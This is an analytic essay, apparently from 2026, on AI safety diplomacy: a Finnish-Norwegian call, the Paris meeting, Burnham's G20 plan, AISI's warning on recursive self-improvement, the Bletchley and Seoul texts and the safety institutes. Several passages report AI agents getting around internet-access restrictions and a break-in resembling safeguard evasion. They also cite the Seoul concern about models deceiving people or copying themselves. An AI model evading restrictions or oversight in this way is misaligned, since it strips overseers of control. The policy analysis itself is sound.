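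The declaration has familiar weaknesses. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's communiqué gives no timetable or sanctions. Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese prime minister, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which seems to be a polite reservation about common rules. BetaKit counted six governments behind the declaration, so several of the ten that took part did not sign it that day. The September call's largest proposal, an institution, also nearly disappeared. The Paris signatories will study a "specific mechanism" for international cooperation, which seems to concern warnings and incident reports, while the institution proposed in September was also to set standards and enable verification.

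The September call plausibly influenced the later one, but Macron would probably have held a similar meeting anyway. France held the G7 presidency, Støre had publicly hoped that the G7 would take up the subject, and both initiators of the September call then joined Macron's meeting. However, ABC Color presents the meeting as a continuation of contacts between political leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, three months before the call. Macron had also objected that June to Washington's restrictions on Anthropic's models, so he had his own reason to bring governments and developers together. His announcement, printed in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), cites the speed of AI and the risks already seen, and does not mention the Finnish-Norwegian initiative. The September call may have made it easier to attract participants,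 and may have given the drafters a list of requests that other governments had already accepted.

### Britain before the call

In Britain, Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". More than a year after the election the government had introduced no such bill, as a LabourList contributor complained in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), blaming competing priorities. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 still listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one, with a single regulator.

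The subject was nevertheless already high on the British agenda twelve days before Finland and Norway launched their call. On 9 September Burnham told the House of Commons that AI posed risks to national security but could also help reduce them. He had by then given Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI safety, a seat at the cabinet table. On the same day Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, asked Burnham, Guterres and the head of the OECD for a new multinational treaty on superintelligence. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports all three events.

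That day Burnham was asked about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The government replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only a week earlier. Both can be true, because AISI has the skills and money to test models but needs the developer's consent to get access to them. A law could change this in a way that a declaration could not.

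### AISI's letter

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of Commons committees question the prime minister, and asked AISI to publish its earlier letter briefing him on the risks. The letter was mainly about recursive self-improvement. AISI wrote that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of doing so without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

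AISI's staff "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, and that the harm could be significant. They also wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

These statements rest on different kinds of evidence. The remark about safety techniques concerns a lack of proof, so it would be true even if the techniques turned out to work, and a developer could rebut it by producing the proof. The conclusion about overtaking human control is explicitly a forecast.

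Some measurements support the forecast. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI had found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. At an eight-month doubling time, task length grows about 2.8 times a year, and at five months it grows about 5.3 times.

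That is a large acceleration, but it is more direct evidence about hacking than about self-improvement. A cyber task usually has a clear goal, and success is easy to check. Research on new AI models involves choosing which questions to pursue and judging unclear results. A system could be excellent at hacking and mediocre at this research, so AISI's uncertainty seems appropriate.

Some public accounts understated AISI's uncertainty. Burnham read the reservation aloud, but he also told the committee that "we're at the tipping point", and his office wrote that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". The Associated Press changed "highly uncertain" to "not certain", which is a much weaker reservation. AISI told the prime minister that AI could slip out of control and that nobody could yet rule this out, but a reader of the headlines would think that the government laboratory had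 found it already happening.

### Burnham's guardrails and the Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails for the compact, most of which have a counterpart in the September call.

| Burnham's guardrail | Nearest passage in the September call | Main difference |
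|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Human direction, oversight and control | Burnham describes what people should be able to do |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Burnham addresses developers, the call addresses governments |
| Independent experts can check that developers manage the risks | Independent evaluation with sufficient access | The call also asks for testing before deployment |
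| AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | The opening lines on AI's promise | The call does not discuss deliberate misuse |

The first guardrail combines control and oversight more clearly than the September text did, because it requires that people be able both to notice a fault and to intervene. Burnham left out the call's most ambitious ideas, which were an international institution and a meeting of states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

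The resemblance between the call and the four guardrails is weak evidence of influence, since a British official could have written the guardrails without having read the call. By the autumn, almost everyone who wrote about frontier AI, including Altman and Amodei, was asking for outside evaluation and incident reports.

The timing does not settle the matter either. Burnham said in the week of the launch that he wanted to broker a global agreement during the G20 presidency, so he had formed the plan either beforehand or within days. On 9 November, in connection with the Paris meeting, his government repeated that AI would be at the forefront of the presidency. Støre had asked for exactly this, and Burnham may have been glad to have twenty countries on record in favour. But when Burnham's office explained the 30 November announcement, it cited AISI's letter, his conversations with the heads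 of AI companies and a cyberattack on a government department, and did not mention the September call.

A G20 agreement would have one clear advantage over the call, since the United States and China are both G20 members. Of the September signatories, only Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye are members in their own right, though the European Union is also a member. The G20's membership is also the main obstacle, because the group works by consensus and Trump has said he sees no need for international guardrails. Burnham acknowledged to the committee that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit of November 2027.

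Burnham's interim step is modest. AISI is to publish details of new international standards "for discussion" before the G20 meeting in Miami, which does not commit other governments to anything. Trump was due to host the summit in mid-December, so it had not yet produced anything on AI when Burnham spoke. AISI's draft could still be useful if it specifies how much access an evaluator needs and which incidents count as serious. The September call left both undefined, and no government can implement them without definitions.

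Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. In these ten weeks, this offer came closest to meeting the call's request that countries in all regions have access to trusted evaluation. A small country could in principle ask British experts to help it judge a model it could not test alone, though the offer does not create a fund or guarantee help.

### What Britain did at home, and the missing bill

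Burnham's domestic measures went further than his diplomatic ones. He created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. His government said the Budget had allocated £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, in addition to £200 million from the last spending review.

It is unclear how much of this money will pay for testing models. The Associated Press puts the yearly budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of AISI's, which implies about $80 million a year for AISI. The new money is several times that amount, so either it covers several years or most of it will go to cyber defence. A treasury normally takes weeks or months to settle a sum of this size, so the cyberattack of late November is unlikely to have prompted the spending. The summer's incidents could have prompted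 it and, in theory, so could the call.

The government also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring data centres and managed IT providers under tougher rules and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers had introduced the bill in November 2025, ten months before the call, so the call did not prompt it. Only a small part was new: the government will table an amendment committing it to review whether the rules should cover government services, a natural step after an attack on a government department.

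The announcement still did not include a bill on frontier AI. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but they can decline. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, told ITPro that laboratories are unlikely to let outsiders look inside voluntarily, and that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. The LabourList contributor wanted a much stricter law that would prohibit the pursuit of superintelligence, with AISI as the regulator.

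One reasonable argument for caution is that companies may speak more openly to a scientific partner than to an inspector who can punish them, so a regulator that loses their confidence might learn less. But this argument holds only if the companies do open their models, and the report about Anthropic in September suggests that they sometimes don't. A modest law that required access to models and left AISI's scientific role alone would address most of the concern. It would also make the third of Burnham's guardrails a legal duty for any developer that sells in Britain.

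### The EU ministers' meeting

On 1 December EU ministers discussed AI safety in Brussels. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, citing Politico, reports that Zoltan Tanach, Hungary's technology minister, said the EU should speak with one voice and initiate an international agreement. Hungary had earlier proposed, among other measures, placing outside evaluators in the laboratories that develop advanced models.

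The headline suggests more agreement among the ministers than their remarks do. Anne Le Hénanff of France wanted Europe to play an important role in shaping safety frameworks. Liisa-Ly Pakosta of Estonia spoke of a global understanding of risks such as AI-enabled propaganda and autonomous weapons. Dariusz Standerski of Poland stressed investment and an automated response to cyberthreats, while Karsten Wildberger of Germany said that Europe needed to catch up with the leading developers. These views are compatible with a global agreement, but only the Hungarian minister is reported as proposing that the EU start one, and the article describes no decision.

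The signatories of the September call did not appear to lead this discussion or press a shared programme, although one would expect them to if the call had shaped it. Hungary, which pushed hardest, was not on the launch list. Germany was on the list, but its minister talked about catching up. That may be because a head of government and a digital minister have different jobs, and a single meeting is weak evidence about either country.

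Hungary's proposal also resembles Amodei's more closely than it resembles the call. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, and he repeated the request in a new essay on 30 November. Under the call, evaluators would have "sufficient access", which might mean a few weeks of remote testing. An evaluator who works inside the laboratory sees a model while it is being trained and can follow how the company responds to a warning. UA.News says that Amodei's new essay intensified the ministers' discussion.

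The remarks about catching up and investment have a different background, which is Europe's worry about depending on American AI. The German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, argues in *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* that the brief suspension of Anthropic's models in June confirmed this worry and gave Brussels a new incentive to seek technological sovereignty. That goal can conflict with safety, because a government that wants European companies to catch up quickly has less reason to impose costly tests on them. It may, however, have more reason to want tests of the American models it depends on.

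### The signatories at home

Finland's expert group on AI did not result from the September call, though the due date of its report could make it look that way. Foreign Minister Elina Valtonen decided to appoint Finnish and international experts to examine what AI means for the country's foreign and security policy, with a report due by the end of November. The Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Valtonen to appoint expert group* was online by 4 September, more than two weeks before the call's launch. The group's brief also concerns Finland's own security and competitiveness rather than testing models or reporting incidents.

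It is still unclear whether the call led to any law, budget, institute or directive in Norway, Germany, Canada, Australia or Singapore. Canada, Singapore and Australia had all announced AI safety institutes before September 2026, so the existence of these institutes doesn't show that the call had an effect. A new power to demand access to models, or new funding that a minister justified by citing the call, would be much better evidence.

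The signatories' demonstrable actions were diplomatic. Canada, Finland and Norway signed the Paris Call, and the Dutch and Bahraini leaders attended that meeting. Only the online meeting of 28 October clearly would not have taken place without the September text, which was its subject, so the text did affect the diplomatic agenda.

### The United Nations

The call's most ambitious request was to UN member states, and the only clear sign of progress on this request is Guterres's welcome. Neither the Paris Call, as ABC Color describes it, nor Burnham's announcement mentions a UN resolution on the proposed institution. This is only weak evidence that none was under way, because the General Assembly's committees work on draft resolutions through the autumn and the Assembly adopts many of them in December. A text could have been in negotiation without any leader mentioning it.

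The initiators' remarks suggest that they were not in a hurry to go that way. Stubb told Politico that he and Støre personally preferred a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but that they had to leave the options open so that people would not reject the idea merely because the body would come under the UN. Enikos.gr reads this as a reference to Trump's scepticism about the organisation. Støre was looking to the G7 and the G20.

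This is a sensible tactic, and the G7 and the G20 can bring the right governments together, but neither has permanent staff who could measure models or keep records of incidents. If every forum expects another to set up the institution, nobody will. By early December the French had agreed to study a mechanism and the British had promised standards for discussion, but neither had taken responsibility for the institution.

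### What else could have caused these changes

The companies' own warnings may also explain what governments did after the call, and their effect is the hardest to separate from the call's because they led to the call too. On 16 September, five days before the launch, Støre said that if the heads of three arms manufacturers had announced that they were losing control of what they made, governments would have stepped in. He was already in close contact with colleagues abroad, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He was reacting in part to a warning from Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

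Burnham was answering questions about the same warnings in London that month. If those warnings led Støre to write a call and Burnham to plan a G20 agreement, the two texts would be similar and the call would come first, even if neither had influenced the other.

The timing of Burnham's guardrails and the EU ministers' discussion fits a response to the companies and to fresh evidence better than a response to the September call. If the call had been the main driver, the British and European steps should have followed it closely or come mostly from signatories. The Paris Call came seven weeks after it, on the initiative of a government that had not signed in September, and the guardrails and the ministers' discussion came three weeks later still. Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November. On 30 November Burnham went before the committee and Amodei published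 his essay, and within hours Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published one too. The EU ministers met the next day. The September call could still have had a slower influence by making officials readier to act when the next warning came.

In his essay, Amodei called for much more than the governments had. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that he wanted the American government to be able to halt the development of a model too powerful to contain easily. He also asked Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train future ones. Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

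These companies have interests of their own. Anthropic had gone public two weeks earlier, and Amodei's essay also backed three bills that would tighten export controls on advanced American technology such as AI chips. Rules that slow everyone down can benefit the company that is ahead. But the delay he announced, if he meant it, put Anthropic at a disadvantage against its competitors. He postponed the main training of a new model by at least six weeks and noted that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

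That delay is a change in a developer's behaviour, but its stated purpose was to improve the company's safeguards, and nothing links it to the call. OpenAI also paused training of its latest models within days of the call, the Associated Press reported by 25 September. But the Press Trust of India traced the pause to an incident on 20 September, in which an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The break-ins and escapes of the summer and autumn are enough to explain both companies' caution, and are a large part of why governments acted as they did.

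The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and state pensions, forced some services offline in the last full week of November. It prompted the urgent investigation, the review of every department's cyber defences and the amendment to the cyber bill. But Burnham's G20 plan was already at least two months old by then, and a budget of £500 million had probably been settled before the attack.

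AI's role in the attack is also uncertain. In the written statement, Burnham's office said that its speed and nature "suggested" that AI tools had enabled it, while investigations were continuing. In the Associated Press report, he says outright that it was "enabled using AI tools". Burnham also said that Britain saw more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Without the numbers, it is hard to know how large the increase was, because four attacks in November after three in the previous six months would fit the description. Investigators who have just learned to look for signs of AI will also find more of them.

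The Business Times reports that sweeping Democratic victories in the US midterms and growing public concern had also made safety legislation more likely. If Congress passes a law on testing in 2027, the voters and the companies would explain it better than the September call would, even though the call came first and some of its wording may well match the law's.

Influence is easier to trace through ideas that came from only one source. Independent evaluation and incident reporting were already widely proposed by September, so it is hard to tell whose arguments persuaded governments to adopt them. The proposal to place outside evaluators inside the laboratories was recognisably Amodei's, and Hungary's plan included it. The September call differed from other proposals in asking for a meeting of states when a model crosses a capability threshold, an institution to verify frontier models, and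 access to evaluation for every region. By early December no government had itself proposed such a meeting, and the institution had become a subject for study. Only the request for access had received something like an answer, when Burnham offered to share AISI's expertise, but his office did not say where the idea came from.

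## The Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul statements

Governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, the first day of a summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Unlike the September call, the declaration was signed by both the United States and China, so its supporters cannot blame those countries' absence for anything it failed to achieve. It is also three years old, so its effects have had time to appear.

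### What Washington and Beijing both signed

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists Brazil, India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine as signatories, along with the main Western governments. New Zealand joined in October 2024. Ten of the 20 countries behind the September 2026 call had signed at Bletchley. No Nordic or Baltic country had, including Finland and Norway, so the initiators of the later call were not among the original signatories.

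The signatories warned of loss-of-control problems "relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might do something other than what people want. They said these problems arise partly because nobody fully understands what frontier models can do, which makes their abilities hard to predict. They accepted that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic" and were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration mentions "appropriate human oversight" once, in a list of about ten matters that need attention, but does not say that AI must remain under human control.

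The Bletchley Declaration says developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing and evaluation. It also encourages "context-appropriate transparency" about companies' plans to measure and limit dangerous abilities. Each company can decide for itself what suits the context, and the declaration doesn't assign anyone outside the company to check. The September call went further and asked for qualified evaluators with sufficient access.

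In another respect the Bletchley Declaration was more demanding, because the governments wrote about their own conduct. They resolved to intensify their cooperation and to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and they looked forward to meeting again in 2024. They did meet again, in Seoul, but the rest of what they said they would do is too general to check.

The declaration doesn't cover capability thresholds, incident reports, verification, liability, military AI or the pace of development. It also doesn't mention AI safety institutes, which weakens the claim that it created them. Its closest reference is to developing "relevant public sector capability".

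These gaps probably explain why both powers could sign, since neither had to change a policy. The text refers twice to differences in national circumstances and legal frameworks, and it recommends regulation that is "pro-innovation and proportionate". It also has a passage on helping developing countries, a regular theme of Chinese diplomacy.

On the second day a smaller group, which did not include China, went beyond the broader group's shared warning and planned some work. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that backed cooperation between governments and developers on testing new models.

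### Seoul

Britain and South Korea held the follow-up summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced two main texts and an annex. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints all three.

| Text | Date | Who backed it | China | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | A shared warning about frontier AI |
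| Bletchley testing statement | 2 November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and 10 companies | Not included | Government involvement in testing |
| Seoul Declaration, with its Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Not included | A planned network of safety institutes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Took part, did not sign | A plan to identify thresholds for severe risk |

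The same ten countries backed the testing statement and then the Seoul Declaration: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The ministers' list is close to the Bletchley one, but it adds Mexico and New Zealand and omits Brazil, Ireland and China.

China sent representatives to the ministers' session, and the UK government said they had engaged in the discussions, but MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) confirms that China was not part of the agreement. Its reasons are unclear. It may have objected to the content. The ministers recognised a role for governments in promoting outside evaluation of models developed on their territory and planned to work together on testing guidelines, and the Chinese government may not have wanted foreigners involved in how it tests Chinese models.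 It may also not have wanted to endorse an agenda that a group without China had set the day before.

The ministers were more specific about control than the signatories at Bletchley. They recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it was able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying or adapting itself without a person's explicit approval. They also listed "meaningful human oversight" among the principles of AI safety.

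### The missing thresholds

The most important new idea at Seoul was that governments should work out in advance when a model is too dangerous to go without safeguards. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could cross them. They had the "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

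Under that wording, ministers could draw up a proposal, discuss it and reject it, and still have done what they planned. The British government's press release made it sound firmer, with countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* described a commitment to agree on the thresholds collectively.

Judging by later texts, governments appear never to have agreed on the thresholds, though officials may have exchanged drafts in private. The September 2026 call names no threshold, although nine of the 20 countries behind it had signed the Ministerial Statement and would have known of any that had been agreed. Burnham's four guardrails contain none either.

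Setting thresholds was also difficult. Finding out whether a model is dangerous without safeguards requires testing it with the safeguards off, which only the developer can allow. The ministers' suggested criteria included a model's abilities and tendencies, the strength of its safeguards and the larger system around it, so the same model could be above the threshold in one product and below it in another. Sixteen companies had promised at the same summit to set their own thresholds, which may have made the governments' work seem less urgent.

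The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 looked a lot like the evasion of safeguards that the ministers had described two years earlier. Governments had not agreed on a threshold, so they had no shared standard for deciding whether the break-in had crossed one, and they had no agreed procedure to start if it had.

### Who founded an AI safety institute, and when

The institutes are the most visible result that governments claim for these summits.

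| Government | First announcement | Start of work | Announced before the Bletchley summit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 26 October 2023 | November 2023 | Yes, by six days |
| United States | 1 November 2023 | Early 2024 | No, on its first day |
| Japan | December 2023 | February 2024 | No |
| Canada | April 2024 | November 2024 | No |
| Singapore | By May 2024 | May 2024 | No |
| South Korea | May 2024 | November 2024 | No |
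| France | By January 2025 | January 2025 | No |
| Australia | November 2025 | Early 2026 | No |

The European Commission's AI Office, which started in 2024, does similar work but also enforces the AI Act. The European Parliament had proposed an AI office in June 2023, months before the summit. Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre. India announced an institute in January 2025.

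### Did Bletchley create them?

British ministers have made the strongest claim for the summit. In the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that Britain had launched the first institute at Bletchley and that "Numerous countries followed suit". Donelan made the same claim. The dates mostly fit this claim, as six of the eight governments in the table announced their institutes after the summit.

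The two earliest and most important cases fit this pattern poorly. Sunak announced the British institute in a speech before anyone had signed the declaration, and he built it out of a government taskforce. His government later credited the institute with £100 million of initial funding, but it had announced that money for the taskforce in April 2023, before it announced the summit in June.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October that gave the standards agency NIST, part of the Commerce Department, new work on testing. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the American institute in London two days later, on the day her government joined the declaration. Her officials must have prepared the institute before the declaration came out, so the declaration could not have caused its creation. The summit may well have determined the date of the announcement, because vice-presidents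 usually want something to announce on such visits.

A common cause could explain much of the rest. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, governments everywhere found they had few people who could judge such systems. Setting up a small expert body is an obvious response.

The best argument for Bletchley's influence is that so many governments chose the same design. The United States, Japan, Canada, Singapore and South Korea all set up or named an "AI safety institute" within about a year of Britain's, though they could have given the job of testing AI to a regulator, a university or an intelligence agency. Shared worry about ChatGPT would explain the new interest in testing, but not the shared name. They were copying somebody, and Britain had used the summit to promote its model to them.

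Membership of the institutes' later network helps to separate the effects of the summit from those of the declaration. Eight of the ten countries that backed the testing statement joined the network when it started in 2024. Of the 18 that signed the declaration but not the statement, only Kenya joined, so signing the declaration by itself went with almost no institution-building. The comparison isn't a fair experiment, because the ten were mostly rich countries with many AI researchers, which were more likely to found institutes anyway. But if the declaration had caused countries to found institutes, one would expect more institution-building among the other 17.

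Britain's example and the Bletchley summit probably led several governments to set up their institutes sooner and in a similar form. The declaration contributed less, though it may have been indirectly necessary, because leaders rarely travel to a summit with nothing to sign. Without Bletchley, the United States would probably still have had some federal body testing models by 2024, perhaps under another name.

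### Britain's institute in late 2026

The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change was smaller than the new name suggests, because the institute still studies loss of control and wrote to Burnham about it in November 2026. The institute has no independent legal status and describes itself on its website as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

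AISI is well funded by the standards of such bodies. On 24 October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI to test new systems and develop technical standards. That is a little under a third of the £415 million that *Budget Bytes*, by the technology trade association techUK, counts for AI security in the autumn Budget. The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million covers, but it is perhaps twice AISI's current annual spending.

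AISI has no guaranteed access to the models. In late September, days after the launch of the Finnish-Norwegian call, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them, as Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported. On 12 October Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that Washington had reversed the policy. When Bloomberg asked how long this would last, he said that a country that relies on somebody else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

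The United States had signed both Seoul texts, and the Statement of Intent mentioned sharing information about models "as appropriate". Each government could decide what was appropriate, so Washington could not be accused of breaching the statement. The Telegraph reported that Narayan got the access back by lobbying, though he himself credited a summit with King Charles III where ministers and technology executives had talked.

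### The American centre

The American body has had three names in three years. The Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and a related consortium of more than 280 organisations dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026, as MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* reports. In late September, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* notes that under the order the new term covers the same technologies as the old one. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

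According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the administration hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously, said the White House had asked staff to report to it informally.

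Critics fear that the White House could soften findings the industry dislikes. Others argue that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right. Outsiders can't tell whether findings have been softened if the centre publishes none, so resuming publication would be the simplest way to answer the critics.

The centre still works on testing. In October the company Scale AI released a test of 600 chemistry questions, developed with CAISSI, to measure how far models help with work that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. Turning the Seoul ministers' concern about chemical weapons into a threshold would require this sort of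 evidence, though the company, not the government, released it.

Congress could make the centre harder to rename or neglect by establishing it in law. In June the House science committee advanced a bill to do this by Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A declaration can encourage a government to found an institute, but without such a law the next government can change the institute at will.

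### The network of institutes

The network's link to a diplomatic text is much better documented than that of the institutes. In the Seoul Statement of Intent, leaders expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network". Six months later, on 21 November 2024, officials from nine countries and the European Commission launched it in San Francisco. They said they were building on the Statement of Intent in their mission statement, which appears in the Canadian government's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Every founding member except Kenya had signed the Statement of Intent. Britain and the United States had already agreed to work together earlier in 2024, so some cooperation would have happened without it, but a ten-member network probably would not have formed so soon.

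In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) emphasises the removal of "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a refocus on long-term priorities. The new name may also have helped to keep the United States in the network, because the Trump administration had already removed "safety" from the name of its own institute. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists ten members at the renaming, the same ten that founded the network, including the United States.

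The network now works mainly on how to test models well. Its members have since met in Seoul and published a document on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Common methods are useful because governments that test the same model differently may reach opposite conclusions without knowing why. But the Seoul leaders had also written of exchanging information about models and monitoring incidents, which a guide to testing doesn't do. The network can't require a developer to open a model to testing or a member to act on a bad result.

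Rebecca Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, calls the network one of the summits' "most tangible policy innovations". That is fair, since the summits produced few others. The network's largest task may still be ahead, since it appears to be the one whose work the signatories of the Paris Call want to use for a common evaluation framework.

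### The International AI Safety Report

Britain announced the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley, although the declaration promises only in general terms to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before the summit in France, and the latest in February 2026, before the summit in New Delhi.

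About 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated experts to advise on the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, but Bengio and his fellow writers kept control of the text. This arrangement kept China involved in shared scientific work after it had stayed out of the Seoul agreements, and it meant the writers did not have to negotiate every sentence with diplomats.

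The report is the easiest of Bletchley's outcomes to credit to the summit. Scientists would have kept publishing surveys of AI risk without the summit, but they could not have made governments nominate advisers or put the results on the next summit's agenda. The report's influence on policy is harder to show. The leaders at Seoul intended to use such assessments to guide their policies "where appropriate", and a government can read the report carefully without acting on it.

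The report now has a rival in the first assessment from the UN's scientific panel, released on 1 July 2026. The panel has 40 researchers and the backing of all 193 member states. Finlay complains that such efforts have largely proceeded separately, and wants the network of institutes to link its work with the panel's. Readers can check the two reports' conclusions against each other, but a government that wants to delay can quote whichever sounds less certain.

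## The Paris and New Delhi summit statements and the UN resolutions

After Seoul, the hosts of the AI summits sought and got more signatures. About 60 countries backed the Paris summit statement in February 2025, and nearly 90, including the United States, China and Britain, backed the New Delhi declaration a year later. The 193-member UN General Assembly adopted three resolutions on AI without a vote between March 2024 and August 2025.

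The summit texts lost most of their content on risk over time, and the New Delhi declaration does not contain the word "risk". The number of signatories is unlikely to explain this, because the UN's members had accepted stronger language in 2024, with more than twice as many governments involved. One of the UN resolutions also created a scientific panel that is still working.

### Paris, and two refusals

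France and India co-chaired the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) opens by mentioning participants from over 100 countries, many of which did not sign it. Business Standard (2025) counted 58 signatory countries plus the European Union and the African Union, while HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories, including the Vatican. China, France and Australia signed, according to Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025).

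The signatories listed six priorities: widening access to AI, making it safe and trustworthy, encouraging innovation without letting a few firms dominate the market, improving work, limiting damage to the environment, and coordinating governance internationally. Almost any government could claim to share these aims. Smaller groups produced the more concrete results. France, India, Germany and others launched a platform for AI in the public interest, and some governments planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

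EU governments agreed to endorse the statement before the summit opened. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all delegations had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February, after two extensions. So leaders had little left to negotiate in Paris, and a government that disliked the text could mainly choose whether to sign.

The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement. The US government gave little formal explanation, but Vice-President JD Vance warned in a speech at the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security.

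The two governments' stated reasons were nearly opposite. The Americans objected to the summit's emphasis on regulation, while the British thought the statement didn't address security enough. Critics suspected that Britain was simply following Washington, which Downing Street denied. Later that week, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The change fits both explanations, since the new name matched Britain's stated concern and would also have pleased the Trump administration.

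### New Delhi

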